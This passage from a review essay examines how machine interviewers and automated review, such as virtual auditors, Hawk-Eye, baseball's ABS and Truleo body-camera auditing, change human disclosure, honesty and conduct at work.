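Internal auditors ask employees about broken rules, which is closer to oversight than asking about sleep. Pickard, Schuetzler and colleagues (2020) built a virtual auditor, an animated face that conducts interviews by itself, and compared it with human interviewers. Their paper, *Innovative accounting interviewing*, reports that employees were 21 to 32 percent more likely to disclose a violation to the virtual auditor.

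The results in *Scaling the Future of Collecting Internal Audit Interview Evidence* (Pickard and Wood, 2022) show that those figures are percentage points. In one experiment, the researchers worked with a private university's audit group to ask 129 part-time employees whether they had worked more hours than allowed, claimed too many hours or done personal business on paid time. Another experiment used experienced human interviewers, including one with 32 years at a large audit firm, and had a third group of employees fill in a survey.

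| Employees who admitted at least one violation | Virtual auditor | Human auditor | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers chosen to resemble new auditors | 65% | 44% | – |
| Experienced interviewers | 54% | 22% | 33% |

In the second comparison, the virtual auditor obtained more than twice as many admissions as professionals who were told to do their best. Both effects are large and concern a question that an employer would care about, but they are imprecise. If the 129 employees were split evenly between human and virtual auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the first gap runs from about 4 to 38 points. One experiment used three human interviewers and the other used four, so their personal manner could account for some of the difference. Pickard and Wood advise organisations to run virtual and human interviews side by side until there has been more testing.

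The survey produced far fewer admissions than the virtual auditor, although nobody was judging the employees in either case. This is evidence against the idea that people open up simply because nobody is judging them. Pickard and Wood suggest that a face makes people want to communicate. But Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems*, found the most disclosure to a recorded voice with no face, and no significant difference between a virtual interviewer and a human one. They concluded that a face can inhibit people. These two explanations cannot both hold in general. A more mundane possibility is that employees skim a survey but have to give some kind of answer to a spoken question.

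Overclaiming hours is a deliberate breach, and people might treat an honest mistake differently. A nurse who gave the wrong dose has less to be ashamed of than someone who overclaimed hours, but may have more to lose. Even so, the employees Pickard and colleagues studied are the closest case here to people reporting their own errors at work.

### A taxpayer with $5,000 to hide

People may be less truthful with tax software than with a human tax preparer. In *Are Individuals More Willing to Lie to a Computer or a Human?* (2020), Ethan LaMothe and Donna Bobek had 211 people read about a taxpayer who had earned $5,000 that did not appear on any official form. Either a tax program or a human tax preparer asked the taxpayer about additional income. Participants thought the taxpayer was significantly more likely to keep quiet about the $5,000 when the program asked.

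LaMothe and Bobek offer two explanations, according to Kathleen DeLaney Thomas's review of the experiment in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Participants thought a human preparer was more likely to notice a lie. They also felt more "social presence" with the human: the exchange seemed warmer and more personal, which would make lying more uncomfortable. Their answers to follow-up questions supported both explanations. In the model from the first section, a human preparer would raise the chance of suspicion, q, as well as the harm M or the inner cost L.

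Participants predicted what an imaginary taxpayer would do, so they could attribute to the taxpayer a lie that they would not tell, or would not admit to telling. Thomas points out that the scenario could also understate the effect, because the human preparer communicated by email, while real clients often talk to their preparers.

### Why candour and cheating can rise together

Employees admitted more to a machine, while participants expected a taxpayer to admit less to one. The difference may lie in which answer looks bad. An employee who padded a timesheet looks bad by admitting it. A taxpayer who tells the preparer about an extra $5,000 in earnings has only the tax to lose, but would look bad if suspected of hiding the money. Similarly, reporting four successes in ten coin tosses isn't embarrassing, but reporting nine invites suspicion.

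If people care less about looking bad to a machine, they will find both kinds of unflattering answer easier to give. The invented numbers from the first section (M = 20, q = 0.3 and L = 3) illustrate how this could happen within one person.

Suppose this person has broken a rule and faces no penalty. Admitting it to a human costs 20, while hiding it costs

0.3 × 20 + 3 = 9,

so the person hides it. With a machine M is zero. Admitting it costs nothing and hiding it costs 3, so the person confesses. Now offer the same person a lie worth 5. Told to a human, the lie costs 9, and the person stays honest. Told to a machine, it costs only 3, and the person cheats. Nothing about this person's character has changed between the two situations.

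If machines weakened only people's conscience (L), people would cheat them more but would also find it easier to hide their faults from them. Only a fall in concern for social image (M) predicts both more cheating and more confession. The extra admissions to computers are therefore some evidence for social image concern over guilt, although Kim and colleagues favoured guilt as the explanation for consumers cheating AI agents. L and M could still both fall, with M falling by more.

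The account also predicts when a machine will fail to draw out the truth. Suppose that an admission brings a penalty S, and that the machine would uncover the fault anyway three times in ten. The person confesses only if

S < 0.3 × S + 3,

which means a penalty below about 4.3. That is small beside the sanctions of 10 and 50 in the first section's examples. A machine should be good at getting people to admit what is embarrassing but cheap, and much less good once an admission could cost them their job.

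The most direct support for this account comes from the consumers in the coin-toss section, who told an AI agent more lies for money but fewer lies to look good. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing studies that used different people and machines in different decades. A better experiment would ask the same employees two questions, one where the truth is embarrassing and one where lying earns money, and randomly assign a person or a machine to ask them. It would count against the account if the machine increased cheating but not confession.

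### A chatbot that seems more judgmental than a professional

Raimi and colleagues (2025) found that people saw a chatbot as more judgmental than a human professional in mental health screening, where fear of judgment keeps many people from seeking help. This contradicts the assumption behind the discussion so far, which the researchers had shared, that people do not expect a machine to think badly of them. In four experiments with between 290 and 1,105 participants each, they showed people the same conversation between a patient and an interviewer, who was supposedly either a chatbot or a human professional. Seeing the chatbot as more judgmental made people less willing to use the service, disclose information to it or follow its advice.

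The researchers then interviewed 41 people to find out why. Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) quotes one of the researchers, Sezgin Ayabakan, as saying that people thought a chatbot could not understand them deeply or validate their feelings. Participants seem to have used "judgmental" to mean that the chatbot reached conclusions too quickly. That differs from the contempt people fear from a person who understands them perfectly well. One of Gratch and colleagues' participants meant this contempt when saying that a human being "would be judgmental".

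In the model, a hasty verdict depends more on S than on M. Someone who expects a machine to misread an admission, and expects consequences as a result, has good reason to keep quiet. This matters a great deal at work, where an engineer who explains a shortcut to an investigator hopes the investigator will appreciate the circumstances, but may not expect software to do so.

The two teams' findings contradict each other less than they appear to. Raimi's participants watched somebody else's conversation and said how willing they would be to disclose, but they didn't disclose anything themselves. Their human alternative was a trained professional, who offers understanding that can make up for the embarrassment. In Los Angeles it was an unseen stranger choosing from a set of recorded questions, who offered little to make up for it, so a machine compares more favorably with the stranger. Still,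 Raimi's experiments are larger and more recent, and they are a strong reason not to set M and S to their most convenient values whenever the listener is a machine.

### Interviews by current language models

The systems in Los Angeles and at the university chose from prepared questions. A language model can follow up on what people say, but people do not necessarily tell it more. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice model from OpenAI interview 15 students about their use of AI tools. The students reported less social pressure but gave shallower answers. The model's questioning may partly explain the shallow answers, since it asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its 428 turns. It also often asked several questions at once, despite instructions not to, and students answered the first and skipped the rest.

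The study had no group with a human interviewer, and AI tools are hardly an embarrassing subject. But other research has also found signs of lower motivation. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes an experiment with 334 people in which those who believed they were chatting with an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner, whether the partner was a human or a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* covers a much smaller study of 22 people, who opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction. If people admit a fault more readily to a machine but explain it in fewer words, an investigator may learn about the problem without learning its cause.

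The results on comfort are more favourable. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most people who took a telephone survey with a language model felt at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with it as with a human. The sample probably left out the people most uneasy about talking to a machine. Respondents came from a panel whose members had not opted out of automated surveys, and anyone who disliked the idea could hang up when the system announced that it was an AI.

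The largest test by far took place in real hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent used a language model and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

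Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 17% more likely to get a job and keep it for at least a month. The AI interviews covered more topics and produced more of what recruiters look for. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%.

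This is good evidence that a language model can collect useful information, but weak evidence of how candid applicants are. Applicants want to impress, and the transcripts do not show which of them admitted to a weakness they would have hidden from a recruiter. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) link the extra information to more consistent interviewing. The AI skipped fewer questions than recruiters and varied less from one call to the next, an advantage it would keep even if applicants were no more honest with it.

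### When people know that a human will read the transcript

The applicants in the Philippines knew that a recruiter would review their interview whether an AI or a human conducted it. They reported about the same stress and comfort with either interviewer. Knowing that a human would decide may have cancelled any relief from talking to an AI, or having a job at stake may have kept applicants tense with either interviewer. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because humans made the decision for every applicant.

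Gratch and colleagues discuss an older survey technique that suggests a delay before anyone sees an answer makes a difference. An interviewer reads out a question, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, even though they know that someone will open the envelope. They seem to be inhibited most by a person forming an opinion while they speak. This fits the coin-toss result, in which experimenters in the background did little to prevent cheating.

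But the person who opens the envelope is usually a stranger. A line manager who reads a transcript knows the employee, will see them the next morning and can affect their pay. Most employers would have a machine ask the questions and a manager see the answers, but neither the envelope nor the Los Angeles experiment shows how people behave when their manager is the reader.

If employees are candid only because they forget about the manager, their candour is unlikely to last. Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that a false sense of privacy would give organisations an easy way to extract sensitive information. *Disclose with Care* (2026) discusses the same danger with interview chatbots, to which people may reveal more than is good for them. Once one employee is disciplined over a transcript, the others will remember that managers read them. Even without such a case, the candour may fade. Gratch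 and colleagues cite a study in which patients who talked repeatedly to a virtual human gave increasingly flattering answers.

An employer who wants to hear about mistakes would do better to say who will read the answers and to promise not to punish mistakes that people volunteer. In the model, the promise matters because the machine removes only the embarrassment, and the punishment, S, is enough on its own to keep people silent. People would have to believe the promise, though, and a machine cannot make it on the manager's behalf. By the same reasoning, the employer would do better not to use one channel for everything. A machine is more promising for collecting reports of faults that embarrass the person reporting them, and a human for taking claims that make the person money, such as hours and expenses.

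## Tennis and baseball officials whose calls are reviewed by machine

People may confess to a machine interviewer because nobody seems to be judging them, whereas tennis tournaments have used a machine since 2006 to show officials' mistakes on a large screen in the stadium. The system, Hawk-Eye, only measures where the ball landed. It uses six to ten cameras and a computer, and its average error is 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide.

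Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) examined how officials' first calls changed once players could have Hawk-Eye check them, in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. Almost no calls in the earlier matches were open to review, so this study, unlike the caption experiment by two of the same authors, looks at the effect of adding machine review where there had been almost none.

### Why a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct

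In tennis, a chair umpire runs the match, and up to nine line judges call whether the ball landed in or out. A player who disagrees can challenge the call, which is then reviewed using Hawk-Eye. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the review confirms the officials' call. They rarely run out, so officials almost always work under the threat of a challenge.

If the officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped the rally. If Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the chair umpire must judge whether the opponent could have returned it, then award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that ruling too, and a replay does not restore the position a player had built up.

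### Working out what the officials first called

Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard in both periods. Their data covered 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 before challenges were allowed and 589 after.

The position records do not include the calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have wrongly called it in. If a first serve landed in and the player served again, the officials must have wrongly called it out. The researchers used tournament records to identify the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. When they checked their method against video of 43 matches, it linked 136 of 144 challenges to the correct point.

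### More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls

The table shows how the rate of mistakes changed under review, after adjusting for the ball's speed and position, the score and the type of match.

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Wrong "in" call | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Wrong "out" call | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
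| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | Wrong "out" call | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Only the last of these changes is statistically significant by itself. The evidence for a shift is stronger when the changes are combined, since the change just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two inside bands by 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

Before machine review, officials leaned toward calling close balls "out". They mistakenly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed just outside the line, and the overall error rate implies that they mistakenly called "out" on about 40% of those that landed just inside. Under review, both rates were around 35%.

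Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the estimate fell from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15), partly because the sample was much smaller. A leading official from the time told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and grading had not changed. Grading did not use Hawk-Eye data for the first couple of years, so officials had little formal penalty to fear. In the first section's model, S was small, and the main new consequence of a wrong call was the embarrassment of a public reversal and any argument that followed.

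But officials who only wanted to avoid reversals should have shifted the other way, toward calling balls out. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. If an official thinks a ball has a chance c of being in, calling it in leads to a reversal with probability 0.34 × (1 − c), and calling it out does so with probability 0.22 × c. These are equal when c is about 0.61, so such an official would call a ball in only when at least 61% sure. An official who instead called a ball in whenever it was more likely in than out would have to mind an overturned "out" call about one and a half times as much as an overturned "in" call.

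This supports the researchers' suggestion that officials were avoiding the more awkward kind of reversal, though only roughly, because the chance of a correction may be different for the very closest balls. Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out, and the researchers cannot separate the two explanations.

### Calls after a public reversal

Officials also seemed to adjust during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, they were more likely to make the opposite call on later close balls. To separate the effect of being wrong from the effect of being challenged, Almog and colleagues compared overturned calls with upheld ones. An overturned "out" call was associated with an extra shift of 11.5 points toward "in" (p = 0.004), and an overturned "in" call with an extra shift of 6.7 points toward "out" (p = 0.078). Officials may have reacted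 more strongly to overturned "out" calls, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. The analysis compares calls with others in the same match, and a match has only about five balls within 20 mm of the line. Suppose an official calls two of four such balls "in" and two "out", in random order. If the first call is "out", two of the remaining three must be "in", so the official appears to have become more generous without having changed. Using upheld calls for comparison reduces this problem but probably does not remove it, because a wrong call differs more than a correct one from the call that the ball's position would predict.

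### Whether officials relaxed because Hawk-Eye would correct them

People often worry that automatic correction will make people less careful. In the model, correction could lower L, because people feel less guilty about a mistake if someone will correct it. But a public reversal encourages care by making it both more likely and more damaging to look bad.

Tennis officials did not become noticeably less accurate when their calls were subject to machine review. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, they made 1.1 percentage points fewer mistakes under review, from a baseline of 13.6%. The standard error is 0.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7 points fewer mistakes to 0.5 points more. A large decline in care is therefore unlikely, though nobody measured effort directly.

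The average combines different results for serves and other shots. Mistakes on other shots fell by 2.3 points (standard error 1.2), while mistakes on serves did not change overall. Serves are much faster, at about 150 km/h against 83 km/h, so extra attention has less room to help. For serves within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because mistakes on serves slightly further from the line fell. Officials who lean toward calling "in" on balls they can barely see will miss more balls that land out.

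Earlier accounts of the research by Almog and colleagues were more favourable to review. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, a September 2026 paper on baseball umpires, Lee, Han and colleagues cite the research as finding fewer errors overall on close calls and attributing the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled. In their November 2026 version, Almog and colleagues report no evidence that accuracy worsened, and they treat that burden as one of several possible explanations.

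Tennis is also a mild test of the worry that people relax when they have a safety net, because mistakes were corrected only if players noticed and challenged them. Players got only 28% of the mistakes within 100 mm of the line corrected, so officials who relaxed would have seen most of their extra mistakes stand. An AI reviewer that checks everything and quietly fixes what it finds would give people more reason to relax.

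### What the change in behaviour is worth

A review system may change the mistakes workers make. An organisation deciding whether to buy one would miss this if it only calculated how many of its workers' current mistakes the system would correct. Almog and colleagues show how much the change can matter, using calls on balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
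|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Left after review, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Left after review, given how officials did change | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Suppose each uncorrected mistake costs $100 and corrections are free. If officials had not changed, review would have removed 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls, saving about $370. It actually removed 4.9, saving about $490, or roughly 32% more.

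The result can reverse if one mistake costs more than the other. The change in behaviour left 0.4 more wrong "in" calls and 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls per 100 calls. These effects cancel out if a wrong "in" call costs four times as much as a wrong "out" call. If it costs more than that, the change in behaviour makes review less valuable. For example, if a wrong "in" call costs $1,000 and a wrong "out" call costs $100, review would save $2,073 per 100 calls if behaviour stayed the same, but it saves $1,841 once the change in behaviour is included.

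Correcting a mistaken call also has drawbacks. If these are as bad as letting the mistake stand, the only benefit of review is that officials make fewer mistakes in the first place.

The 32% is less certain than the method because it comes from raw counts, in which total first-call mistakes fell by 1.4 per 100. After adjustment, the fall was 1.1 per 100 and not statistically significant. If the true fall were zero, the extra benefit would be much smaller.

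The calculation is useful outside sport because the rules for correcting mistakes give workers reasons to prefer one kind of mistake over another. Suppose software checks decisions about welfare benefits. When it catches a wrong refusal, the office sends the money, but when it catches a wrong payment, the caseworker has to ask the family to pay it back. Caseworkers who dread that conversation might start refusing more doubtful claims. Their total number of mistakes could stay the same or fall while more families went without money they were owed.

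### Baseball's challenge system

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges every pitch the batter does not swing at. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, an area above the plate whose height depends on the batter's height. Otherwise, it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base.

South Korea's baseball league began using a machine to make all ball and strike calls in 2024. In 2026, Major League Baseball adopted a compromise, the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), in which the umpire makes the call and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. When Major League Baseball surveyed fans in 2024, 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026).

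In its first season, ABS overturned 54% of the calls that players challenged (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*), but most calls went unchallenged. By late August, players were getting about 2.3 calls overturned per game. Umpires had missed 10.9 per game in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. At that error rate, baseball's challenge system would also leave about four in five missed calls uncorrected.

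Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from 2026. For each edge of the strike zone, they modelled the probability of a strike call as

1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)).

Here d is how many inches inside the official edge the pitch was, and α is how many inches outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies. σ measures how gradually calls change from balls to strikes. If σ is 0.82 inches, the umpire calls a strike 73% of the time when the pitch is 0.82 inches inside the umpire's boundary and 27% of the time when it is that far outside. A change in α means that umpires have moved their boundary, and a smaller σ means that they apply it more consistently.

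In 2026, umpires called a smaller strike zone than the trend from 2015 to 2025 would predict, but their consistency stayed on trend. Among fastballs within three inches of an edge, they wrongly called strikes on 25.0% of pitches outside the zone, compared with an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons, and wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches inside it, the same as before. With changeups, a slower pitch, the shift reduced one kind of error but increased the other, as it did in tennis. Wrong strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, while wrong balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

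This is weaker evidence about review than it looks, because the league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues adjust for the difference, but every umpire got the new zone and the challenge system at the same time, so nobody can fully separate their effects. The direction of the reversals also gives some reason to suspect that the new zone played a part. In the first part of the season, pitchers and catchers got 1,395 calls overturned and batters got 978, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). Pitchers and catchers challenge balls and batters challenge strikes, so most reversals were of calls that made the zone too small. Umpires who cared only about avoiding reversals would have had little reason to shrink it that far.

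Umpires also favoured stars less in 2026. They had tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which helps the batter, and the gap between those batters and others narrowed. But umpires still called the widest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

### Umpires after an overturned pitch

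Lee and colleagues also compared umpires' calls after overturned and upheld challenges in the same game. When ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary then moved outward at the edge nearest the pitch (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inward, but the shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.145). The other edges did not move detectably, and neither change was detectable by the umpire's next game.

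It is unclear how much umpires adjust after a reversal. The simplest reading is that they correct themselves for the rest of the game and then return to their usual zone, but the artefact described for tennis could produce the same results. The analysis compares groups of about eight pitches on average, each from one edge of the zone in one game. A pitch wrongly called a ball early on would make the remaining calls in its group look more generous, without affecting other edges or later games.

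A better test would look at moments when one team has run out of challenges. Only the batting team gains from challenging a strike, and only the fielding team from challenging a ball. If the batting team has no challenges left, a wrong strike will stand, but a wrong ball may still be overturned. The umpire, the crowd and the official zone all remain the same, so a shift toward calling strikes at that point would suggest that umpires respond to the chance of a reversal. Almog and colleagues summarise *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos et al., 2026) as showing that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. If that holds up, it is better evidence of a response to review than the change between seasons, because the new strike zone cannot explain it.

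### A machine's verdict in front of a crowd

Neither sport shows what would happen if a machine replaced a human reviewer. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish officials' response to algorithmic review from their response to review in general. Officials might have changed their calls in the same way if a colleague had watched a replay and overruled them. Football uses human video review, and studies cited by Lee and colleagues find that it partly reduced referees' bias toward the home team. But that is a different outcome in a different sport, so these studies don't show how tennis and baseball officials would respond to human review.

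The embarrassment also still came from people, since thousands of spectators might think less of an official who makes a mistake, while Hawk-Eye and ABS do not. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* describes crowds reacting loudly on the opening weekend whenever a challenge was decided in the home team's favor, although challenges had become routine within three weeks. In the model, the machine raised the chance of exposure and the crowd supplied M. The earlier experiments on lying to machines mostly removed the human audience, so the tennis results do not contradict them.

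Officials faced some of that pressure before machine review. Television replays exposed tennis officials' mistakes, and videos of baseball umpires' bad calls circulated on social media. Jim Reynolds, an umpire supervisor, told Michigan Public (2025) that missed calls weigh on umpires and that "our guys care a lot". The comparison is therefore between delayed public criticism and immediate public reversal, and it may understate the effect of introducing review where mistakes had been private.

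QuesTec, an older baseball system, tracked pitches to assess umpires but could not change a call during a game. Because the league introduced it unevenly, Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and Employee Shirking*, could compare monitored umpires with unmonitored ones. He found that monitoring reduced shirking somewhat, but that umpires followed the league's directives closely even without it. Machine monitoring can apparently have some effect even when the crowd does not see the results, though these umpires still answered to a human employer.

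Hawk-Eye is also far more accurate than most AI reviewers, and Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewer is rarely wrong. An official can hardly blame the machine for a reversal when everyone in the stadium trusts it, but an employee whose report a language model has marked down can plausibly say the model misread it. If only the employee sees the correction, the employee also avoids public embarrassment.

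## Police officers whose camera footage is audited by AI

Sports officials make their calls in public, but a police officer with a body camera can usually expect that nobody will ever watch the recording. According to ProPublica, the footage stored with Axon, the largest American camera supplier, grew from about 6 terabytes in 2016 to more than 100 petabytes by 2024, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video. Departments often review less than 5% of their footage, the criminologist Michael White says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*

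Several companies now sell software that reviews all of officers' camera footage. Researchers have run randomised trials of one such product, Truleo, a language-processing program that transcribes the audio from each camera and rates the officer's language, though parts of its scoring work like a fixed rule. These trials test the effect of adding AI review rather than replacing human reviewers, because the officers without Truleo had very little review of any kind.

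### What cameras did when almost nobody watched

In 2019, The Lab @ DC, a research team in Washington's city government, published a trial in which it randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or not. The cameras had no detectable effect. The Lab @ DC's *About the Results* estimates that, per 1,000 officers, those with cameras had 74 more recorded uses of force a year than those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 97 fewer to 244 more. The estimate for complaints was 57 more, with an interval from 24 fewer to 138 more.

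Other cities had similar results. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and found 17% fewer complaints but no clear effect on use of force, arrests or most other conduct. It could not establish whether officers had behaved better or people had just complained less.

One likely reason is that officers did not expect anyone to look. If supervisors watch a random 5% of recordings, they will see on average one in 20 of an officer's insults. The real chance is probably lower, because supervisors don't choose at random. In *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, Adams, a former police officer who now studies policing at the University of South Carolina, told Asher that a busy sergeant with five videos to audit will probably not pick the six-hour standoff. In the first section's model, this makes p so small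 that the sanction hardly matters.

This explains everyday rudeness better than serious violence. Someone usually reviews the footage after a shooting or a formal complaint, so officers already had reason to expect scrutiny in those cases. AI review should therefore make the most difference to minor misconduct that nobody reports.

### Fewer insults in Aurora, more explanations in Richland County

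*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two preregistered trials of AI auditing, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and the other in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. Aurora was under a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court can enforce, while Richland County had no outside oversight.

The researchers randomly assigned officers to one of three groups. One group carried on as usual. Another could open a dashboard that graded the language they had used the previous day. For the third, the software sent its findings to a supervisor, who passed them on to the officers. Officers got low grades for insults, threats and profanity, and high grades for explaining what they were doing and why.

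Officers with AI auditing had significantly fewer substandard interactions in Aurora and more interactions that were highly professional in Richland County. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cites an early summary of the results, which gave a 57% decrease in Aurora among 220 officers over six months. Truleo's press release *Study: AI-reviewed body cam footage reduces bad behaviors* reports an 82% increase in Richland County, where 180 deputies took part.

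The Denver Post describes the 57% as a drop among all 220 officers. If that includes the control group, some of the drop may have come from pressure on the whole department to reform. It is also hard to tell from either percentage how many encounters changed. A 57% drop could mean that encounters with bad language fell from 7 in every 1,000 to 3, or from 70 to 30.

The two improvements were probably not both flukes. If the AI had no effect and the four results (two outcomes in each of two agencies) were independent, two or more would be significant at the 5% level only about 1.4% of the time. It is much less certain why the agencies differed. Adams and his co-authors think institutional context shaped the effects, and officers under a consent decree may well have taken a bad grade more seriously. But Richland's deputies may have used less bad language to begin with, and a comparison of two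 agencies can't separate these explanations.

### The Arizona trial

White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University led a smaller trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona, which had just under 100 officers between them. The researchers randomly chose which officers got Truleo for six months. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports the results.

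Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons.

These corrections are necessary because a trial that measures many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The researchers made at least twelve comparisons, measuring professionalism, use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations in two departments. If Truleo changed nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. A fall in use of force in one small department is therefore weak evidence by itself. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect on professionalism, so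 it doesn't contradict the larger trials.

### A score that officers can learn

A more basic problem with the professionalism results is that Truleo both audited the officers and supplied the measure of their improvement. Officers can raise their score by learning what the software counts. Adams says in WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* that an officer who uses more than 25 words to explain something gets points for professionalism. Some officers told his team they were deliberately playing by the software's rules. In Arizona, Truleo automatically emailed praise to officers after highly professional encounters, and White found them "acutely aware" of what to say to earn it.

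Even a little of this could have a large effect. In an invented example, 10% of encounters count as highly professional before the trial. Officers then memorise a 26-word explanation that is enough for a high rating and recite it in one in eleven of the remaining encounters. The share rises to about 18%, an increase of 82%, even if nothing else about their conduct has changed.

That could still be an improvement. Adams asks whether it matters that an officer has had no "true change of heart". It may not matter to a driver who wants to know why they were stopped. Jennifer Eberhardt's team at Stanford used AI to analyse nearly 600 stops by police in Oakland, California, and found that stops were more likely to escalate when the officer began with orders instead of reasons.

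But the Oakland officers were not speaking to earn a score. Those who gave reasons may have been calmer people, or may have stopped drivers for lesser offences. A sentence recited for a score doesn't depend on the officer's mood or the seriousness of the stop, so it may do less to prevent escalation. To settle this, a trial would have to measure what happens later in the encounter, as the Arizona researchers did when they counted uses of force.

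Aurora's result is harder to game. An officer who stops swearing at people to get a better rating from the software has still stopped swearing at them, at least on camera. But the officer could still make a threat in polite language or with the camera off. Colorado Newsline's *57% of Aurora police body cam videos contained interrupted footage, audit finds* reports that gaps in the recordings were common in Aurora. Truleo can flag a muted camera, but it can't rate what the camera did not record.

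### Checking the AI against human coders

Researchers could avoid the problem by having people rate a sample of the footage without knowing which officers the AI had audited. *Artificial intelligence in police research* comes closest to this, using a different program called TrustStat. Human coders had already watched hundreds of clips from a randomised trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. The researchers then ran the same footage through TrustStat, which had no data on who had received the training.

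*Artificial intelligence in police research* reports only weak to moderate agreement between human coders and TrustStat, an AI tool. Officers whom the coders saw repeating commands tended to get lower AI scores for respect, with a correlation of −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The coders' ratings of empathy correlated with the AI's respect scores at 0.22. Both methods suggested that the officers' training had worked, but the coders found that trained officers repeated commands less, while the AI found that they sounded calmer and more respectful. Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat and also provided the training, cited trade secrets when it refused to tell the researchers how the tool calculates its scores.

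*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026) seems more favourable to TrustStat, whose median rating of ten Dallas police videos was 89.5, close to the medians of 90.5 to 93.0 from three groups of human coders. But similar medians don't show that the AI and the coders agreed about which videos were better, and ten videos are too few to reveal much disagreement. Polis Solutions also took part in this study.

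Even close agreement between the AI and human coders would not show that the AI's scores are reliable for audited officers. The Virginia Beach officers had no reason to try to raise their TrustStat scores, because their footage was rated only afterwards. Officers who see their scores every day can change the features the AI counts without changing what a human coder would notice. The check therefore has to use footage from officers who know the AI is rating them.

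### When treated and untreated officers work together

Control officers also worked alongside officers who had the AI. If they copied their colleagues' habit of explaining things, the trials would underestimate the AI's effect. Lum and colleagues thought this kind of contamination was likely in many of the camera studies.

Contamination can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose two officers attend a stop, and one normally explains the reason for it. If the officer audited by AI now does all the explaining to score well, that officer's rating goes up and the partner's goes down. The trial then shows a difference between the groups, even though the driver still hears one explanation. Assigning whole shifts or stations to AI auditing would reduce both problems, but an equally precise estimate would require many more officers.

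### Who paid for the evidence

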